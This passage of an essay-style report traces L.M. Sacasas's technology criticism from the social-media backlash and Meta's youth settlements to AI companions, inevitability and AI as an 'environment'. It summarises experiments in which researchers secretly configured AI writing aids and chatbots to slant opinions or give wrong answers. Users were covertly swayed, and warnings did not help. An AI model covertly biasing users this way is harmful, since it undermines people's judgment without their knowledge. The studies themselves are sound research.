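Sacasas later conceded much of this. In *Technoculture and the Plausibility of Unbelief*, Sacasas (2023) wrote that enthusiasm for technology had cooled, but that it wasn't obvious to him that society's relation to technology had changed. He couldn't yet tell whether the backlash had challenged the technological environment or was merely another expression of it. In *The arrogance of the tech-skeptics*, Dee (2026) suspects something similar of the critics themselves, whose bestsellers and paid newsletters have turned opposition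 to technology into a product. She is mainly criticizing the English writer Paul Kingsnorth and his followers, and thinks better of Illich.

But Jacobs may have given up too early. In his introduction to Nicholas Smyth's essay *Smash The Technopoly!*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt says that McLuhan and Postman helped him think about what was happening to the young. Haidt's bestseller *The Anxious Generation* (2024) recommended keeping children off social media until 16. Smyth, a philosopher at Fordham University, argues that the book would be worth having even if nearly all its scientific claims were false, because its deeper message is that societies should regain control over their tools. Most parents and legislators were probably more interested in its claims about children's mental health. The old critique may have needed a more familiar argument, about measurable harm, to influence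 politics.

Smyth also asks his students each year whether they would erase the smartphone and social media from history. Over three years, 81 percent said yes, though he warns that they aren't representative. Like the tourists on the bus, these students could see the harm, even though phones have surrounded them for much of their lives. If habit worked as thoroughly as Sacasas fears, one would expect less regret.

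### The forecast and the record

In its subtitle for the 2018 essay, The New Atlantis predicted that the scandals would only strengthen Silicon Valley "unless we ask deeper questions". Facebook has grown since then, though this doesn't show that the backlash helped it. Its revenue for the whole of 2018 was about $56 billion, while its parent company, now called Meta, reported $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone (Meta, 2026). Facebook had more than 2.2 billion users by early 2019, according to Gorwa. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, gives 3.64 billion daily users, but that figure also covers Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp.

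The early measures fit Sacasas's description fairly well. The $5 billion American penalty of 2019 punished broken promises about privacy. Europe's data protection regulation governs the handling of personal data, and its Digital Markets Act restrains the largest companies' market power. The Digital Services Act deals largely with illegal content, but it also partly regulates ordinary use, because it makes the biggest platforms assess risks to users' mental well-being and offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling.

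Age limits go much further. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major platforms since December 2025, and Dee reports that France and Indonesia followed. A 15-year-old who only wants to swap holiday pictures with her cousins loses her account too, though neither she nor the company has done anything abusive.

In August 2026 Meta also settled with nearly every American state over harm to young users. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026) lists the terms, which include a two-hour daily limit across Instagram and Facebook for users aged 13 to 17, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and limits on visible "like" counts. The settlement also resolves the states' claims over Cambridge Analytica. Minnesota gets $8.5 million for those claims and at least $214 million for the other claims. The state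 calls the daily limit a "hard cap", but according to Meta (2026), parents can lift it and direct messages don't count toward it.

So reform has reached ordinary use, at least for children, and Sacasas's account of it needs correcting. He could still point out that Meta will pay only up to about $18 billion over ten years. That is less than 1 percent a year of its 2025 revenue, which Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* reports as $201 billion. Meta now promotes the terms as an industry standard and wants TikTok and YouTube to adopt them. This looks like the absorption of criticism he described, although any company that has to limit teenagers' time would want its rivals to do the same. The restrictions also end at adulthood, so a girl in Ohio who is limited to two hours a day at 17 has no limit at 18.

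## From 2022 to 2026, the same argument applied to AI

In the summer of 2022, a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, made headlines by claiming that one of the company's chatbots had become sentient. By early 2023, anyone could talk to ChatGPT, and Microsoft had added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. In *The Prompt Box is a Minefield* (2023), Sacasas worried about what a chatbot could do to a lonely person even without being conscious. He set aside the question of sentience and the fear that AI might one day threaten humanity.

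Sacasas started with ELIZA, a chatbot written by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum in the mid-1960s. It imitated a therapist, often by turning a patient's statements into questions. Weizenbaum insisted that it was no therapist, but his secretary once asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Weizenbaum concluded that even a simple program could cause delusional thinking in normal people. Sacasas suggests a kinder explanation, that lonely people found it hard to resist the illusion that someone was listening.

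The companion app Replika gave him a current example. It sold subscriptions that included erotic conversation, and when the company suspended these services after a legal challenge in Italy, some users were distraught. One compared it to losing a best friend, and moderators of a user forum posted advice on suicide prevention. These users had become attached to the app while it was working as its makers intended. A rule requiring a month's notice would have eased their distress but left the attachment itself unchanged.

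Like Illich, Sacasas proposed practicing hospitality as an answer to loneliness. He admitted that this seemed "wholly inadequate". It is inadequate as a response to Microsoft, but someone who has friends to eat with on Fridays may need a chatbot less.

### Fears of extinction

He turned to the larger fears a few months later in *Apocalyptic AI* (2023). The word "apocalypse" comes from the Greek for uncovering, and Sacasas thinks AI reveals that modernity can no longer combine its commitment to the individual person with its drive to overcome human limits. People who had pictured the human being as a bodiless mind controlling the world by reason now fear that a man-made bodiless mind will overthrow them. He says we should understand this as the end of a long development, not the arrival of an alien superintelligence.

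Carrigan (2023), in *AI as modernity's last stand*, wrote that he had doubted the idea at first but kept coming back to it, and that it made sense of the mythology of existential risk. It may well explain why some engineers find the fear so gripping, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, since people can have odd cultural reasons for fearing something that really is dangerous.

Sacasas quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who told Hannah Arendt in 1972 that because people don't know what is ultimately desirable, they should at least avoid bringing about ultimate situations. The engineers could use this remark, and someone who wanted to halt the development of superintelligence could argue the same way, but Sacasas doesn't take it further. He also says little about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend. Judging by the 2018 essay, successful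 alignment wouldn't satisfy him, because an aligned assistant is a technology that works as intended.

He draws some of the connections to his earlier work. In a note to *Apocalyptic AI*, he says that critics used to talk about "Big Data", then about "Algorithms" and social media, and that in some respects they have been discussing the same things all along. But he doesn't mention the 2018 essay there or in the other AI essays from 2023, 2025 and 2026 discussed here, so the parallel with its argument is the reader's inference.

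### Good intentions and inevitability

Sacasas adapted the title of *To Hell With Good Intentions, Silicon Valley Edition* (2024) from a speech Illich gave in 1968 to young Americans who had come to volunteer in Mexico. Illich told them that wanting to help gave them no right to impose themselves on Mexican villagers, and that they would be selling the American way of life whether they meant to or not. Sacasas applied the same argument to the promoters of "AI for good". A company that gives a village school a free AI tutor may mean well and still end up deciding how children there are taught. The comparison is weaker where people ask for the help, as a village without a mathematics teacher might.

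In *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* (2025), Sacasas returned to one of his oldest themes. In 2012 he had coined "Borg Complex", after the aliens in *Star Trek*, for writers who assume that resisting a technology is futile. He now noticed that people who called AI inevitable were working hard to make it so. Ohio State University was requiring students to use AI, Purdue University had made "AI competency" a condition of graduating, and software companies were adding AI features that nobody had requested. Weizenbaum had called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", because those who believe it need not feel responsible for what they do. Like Weizenbaum, Sacasas asked for courage, mostly the ordinary kind that a lecturer might need to disagree with her dean.

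Universities might require AI, as they require statistics, because they expect graduates to need it. Sacasas replies that preparing students for the workforce of the future is often futile, and that universities stand to receive substantial money from technology companies.

### The kite

By June 2026 there was more resistance to AI. In *Do Not Resign From Life* (2026), Sacasas mentions viral clips of audiences booing commencement speakers, and a website where the reporter Karen Hao and her team had mapped organised efforts to resist AI. He thought the AI companies had helped provoke this resistance by advertising their product as a possible threat to humanity. Some of these opponents seem to object to AI itself and not only to its misuse. That is closer to the backlash he had asked for in 2018, though he doesn't make the comparison.

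His own concern in the essay is demoralisation. Clay Shirky, a vice-provost at New York University, had written that professors there had begun to talk of sadness after two years of being vexed, curious, angry or excited about AI. Marc Watkins, another writer on AI in universities, observed that even students who don't use AI can wonder whether their skills still matter, because they see the advertisements and watch their classmates do homework with it.

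Sacasas answers with the example of the swallow-tailed kite. People have built machines that fly faster and farther than this bird, but that gives it no reason to stop flying, because it never flew to prove that it was unique. Likewise, he writes, people should think, write and exercise judgment because doing so makes them happy, whatever a machine can do.

This is good advice for a student who loves writing. It is less useful to a translator whose clients have switched to software, since she can still translate for joy but not for a living. Sacasas says he is mostly leaving the economic side alone. He also concedes in a note that asking what makes people happy requires some account of what people are, the kind of account he had faulted the Center for Humane Technology for lacking.

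### Why care is supposed not to help

Later that month Sacasas published *Your AI Is Not a Tool* (2026), his fullest statement on the subject. He attacks the view that AI is just a tool and that all will be well if people learn to use it properly. "It is an environment," he writes, "and you are in it." A person can put down a hammer, but an environment surrounds and changes her while she believes she is staying the same.

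Sacasas thinks care won't protect the careful user, partly because she applies it to the wrong thing. She checks whether the AI's summary of a report is accurate, and meanwhile gets used to not reading reports. McLuhan compared the content of a medium to the meat a burglar carries to distract the watchdog, and the summary's content distracts her in the same way. Vigilance is also tiring. Pascal thought the Stoics wrongly assumed that people can always do what they can do once, and Sacasas says the same of critics who recommend constant care with machines designed to wear it down. He adds that confidence in one's own vigilance probably makes things worse.

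As evidence, Sacasas points to smartphones and social media, which he describes as a nearly 20-year experiment on the whole of society without a control group. He also quotes a reader at a company of 600,000 people, who reported that the teams using AI most carefully were losing the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one. Sacasas acknowledges that this report is anecdotal. A computer scientist also told him over lunch that he could feel his own judgment shifting.

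He gets firmer support from two recent studies discussed by the writer Charley Johnson. Charley Johnson's *AI Can Change Your Mind Without You Noticing* (2026) was a reply to Steven Johnson, a co-founder of Google's research assistant NotebookLM. Steven Johnson accepts that people can harm themselves by handing their thinking to AI, but argues that AI can also give them more to think about. He likes to give it a draft and ask what he is missing.

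### What the experiments found

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first study, which Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and her colleagues ran on 2,582 people. In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in schools. Some wrote alone, while others used an AI program that suggested phrases as they typed and that the researchers had secretly set to favour testing. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before they began. Afterwards, the program's users favoured testing more than those who had written alone, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The list had a weaker effect. Opinions also shifted among the program's users who accepted none of its suggestions, about 30 percent of the group.

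Another 1,097 people had recorded their views on a subject such as fracking or the death penalty weeks before they wrote about it. Their opinions also moved towards the AI's. The researchers warned some of them about the bias beforehand and told others right afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

The second study, Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), tested reasoning. The researchers gave 1,372 people short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others.

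In the first of three experiments, people working alone got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71 percent right when it was correct and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. Still, they were more confident than those working alone. Across all three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2 percent of the time.

These results make it hard to believe that sensible adults can protect themselves just by being careful. But the researchers in both studies set up the AI to mislead, so the studies tested how people cope with a faulty or biased product, whereas Sacasas's claim is about products that work. An honest assistant might not shift opinions at all. Sacasas quotes with approval Charley Johnson's conclusion from the essay experiments that "the medium is doing the work, not the information". The comparison with the list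 does suggest that writing alongside the AI had some additional effect, but the AI's content determined which way people's opinions moved.

Both studies were also short. Williams-Ceci and her colleagues don't know whether the shift lasts for weeks, and neither study could show a change of character. Shaw and Nave mention research that comes closer to showing one, in which doctors who had repeatedly deferred to AI during endoscopies became worse at diagnosis without it. These doctors lost skill while using a medical product for its intended purpose, which supports Sacasas's argument better than the evidence he chose.

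### From tools to systems, and the Pope

Sacasas takes the distinction between a tool and an environment partly from Illich's later work. Illich came to think that his earlier books were inadequate because he had missed the mid-twentieth-century shift from an age of tools to an age of systems. As far as Sacasas knows, Illich never developed this idea at length. The difference seems to be that people can't stand outside a system and control it as they can a tool. In 1988 Illich said that he wanted to study how tools affect people's perception rather than what people can do with them. By the mid-1990s he was arguing that instruments meant to extend the senses had made the senses useless.

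The idea is easier to accept for a whole society than for one person with a laptop. A woman who never opens a chatbot may still have to answer emails that AI wrote and apply for a job through software that ranks her before anyone reads her letter, and she can't opt out of this. But as one reader of The Convivial Society commented, small, single-purpose systems are still tools in the ordinary sense. A program that only removes noise from a recording is an example. Sacasas had himself written earlier in June that AI is not one thing and is hard to discuss in general. Another reader planned to keep calling AI a tool because a tool doesn't pretend to be anyone's friend.

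Sacasas finds the same mistake in *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical, or formal letter to the Church, on AI. He calls it "otherwise admirable" but follows a critique by his friend Antón Barba-Kay, *Should the Lion Lie Down With the Electric Lamb?* (2026). Leo argues that technology is not neutral because it takes on the traits of the people who design, fund, regulate and use it. Barba-Kay objects that this still makes technology's effects depend on what people decide, which is what people mean when they call it neutral. He compares calling AI a valuable tool that needs vigilance to calling cocaine "a valuable drug that should be snorted with a pinch of salt".

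The joke is a little unfair to Leo, who doesn't think tools are neutral. *On Pope Leo XIV's Letter on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes his statement that every technical tool "embodies choices and priorities" in what it measures and ignores. For example, hiring software that rewards unbroken employment will mark down a woman who took six years off to raise children, even if the person running it means well.

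Still, Leo's view implies that designers and lawmakers could fix the software by making better choices. Barba-Kay worries about something those choices wouldn't fix. In a passage reposted on Bubbles, he grants that using the AI model Claude doesn't stop anyone from reading stories to a child, but says that a trade-off takes place in people's habits. The phrase "reducing technical progress to an instrument" in the Vatican's own summary suggests that he has identified a real disagreement.

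### Training perception

If the damage is to perception, explaining to people how AI works won't repair it. Sacasas therefore proposes to train perception through asceticism, a deliberate discipline of the senses and of what one uses. He takes the term from Illich, who thought that recovering the senses was a condition of friendship. Neither sets out a program of exercises in the passages Sacasas quotes, but one plausible exercise might be to talk a problem through with a colleague, face to face, before asking a machine about it.

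A long-standing reader asked in the comments "what can training do?" if these technologies malform "even the most vigilant and virtuous user", as Sacasas writes. The reader added that if asceticism means learning what to refuse and when, it looks a lot like learning to use AI wisely.

The best reply is that abstaining is different from being careful. A careful radiologist checks the software's finding against the scan. An ascetic one writes down her own finding before she looks at the software's, or works without the software one day a week, so she keeps exercising the judgment that the careful one is only trying to protect. Shaw and Nave's results give this some support. In their second experiment, people who consulted the chatbot once or never did about as well as they would have without one, although they chose to abstain and so may have been unusual. In the third, participants who earned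 money for right answers and learned immediately whether each answer was correct rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the others.

So training can help, though even these participants followed bad advice more often than not. Money and quick correction helped them, not a discipline of the senses. And if people can learn to resist, Sacasas can't also say that care is "beside the point". His disagreement with those who recommend wise use is then about how much abstinence wisdom requires.

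### If the auditors succeed

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Sacasas wrote the essays discussed here before this announcement, so applying his argument to it is this report's inference.

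If the plan succeeded completely, auditors would find every dangerous flaw before release, no model would deceive its users or leak their records, and no company could secretly tune an assistant to favour one side of an argument. A young solicitor might then start work with an assistant that is honest and nearly always right, and let it read her contracts. Sacasas would want to know whether, after ten years, she could still find a bad clause by herself, whether she would still want to, and whether her firm would let her refuse the assistant. Inspecting the model couldn't answer these questions, because they are about her and her firm. A different kind of audit could test her skill by planting errors each year and counting how many she caught.

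The auditors' success might even increase her dependence. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and a clean audit would give her good reason to trust the assistant. If the assistant were almost always right, she would make few mistakes and mainly lose a skill. Many people would accept that loss, as they did with calculators.

Auditors could also do things that asceticism can't. They could catch an assistant with a hidden slant, like the one in the Cornell experiments, where warning people did not help. They could find out before release that a model would help someone break into a hospital's computers. A patient in that hospital may never have used a chatbot, and training her perception would not keep her bedside machines running.
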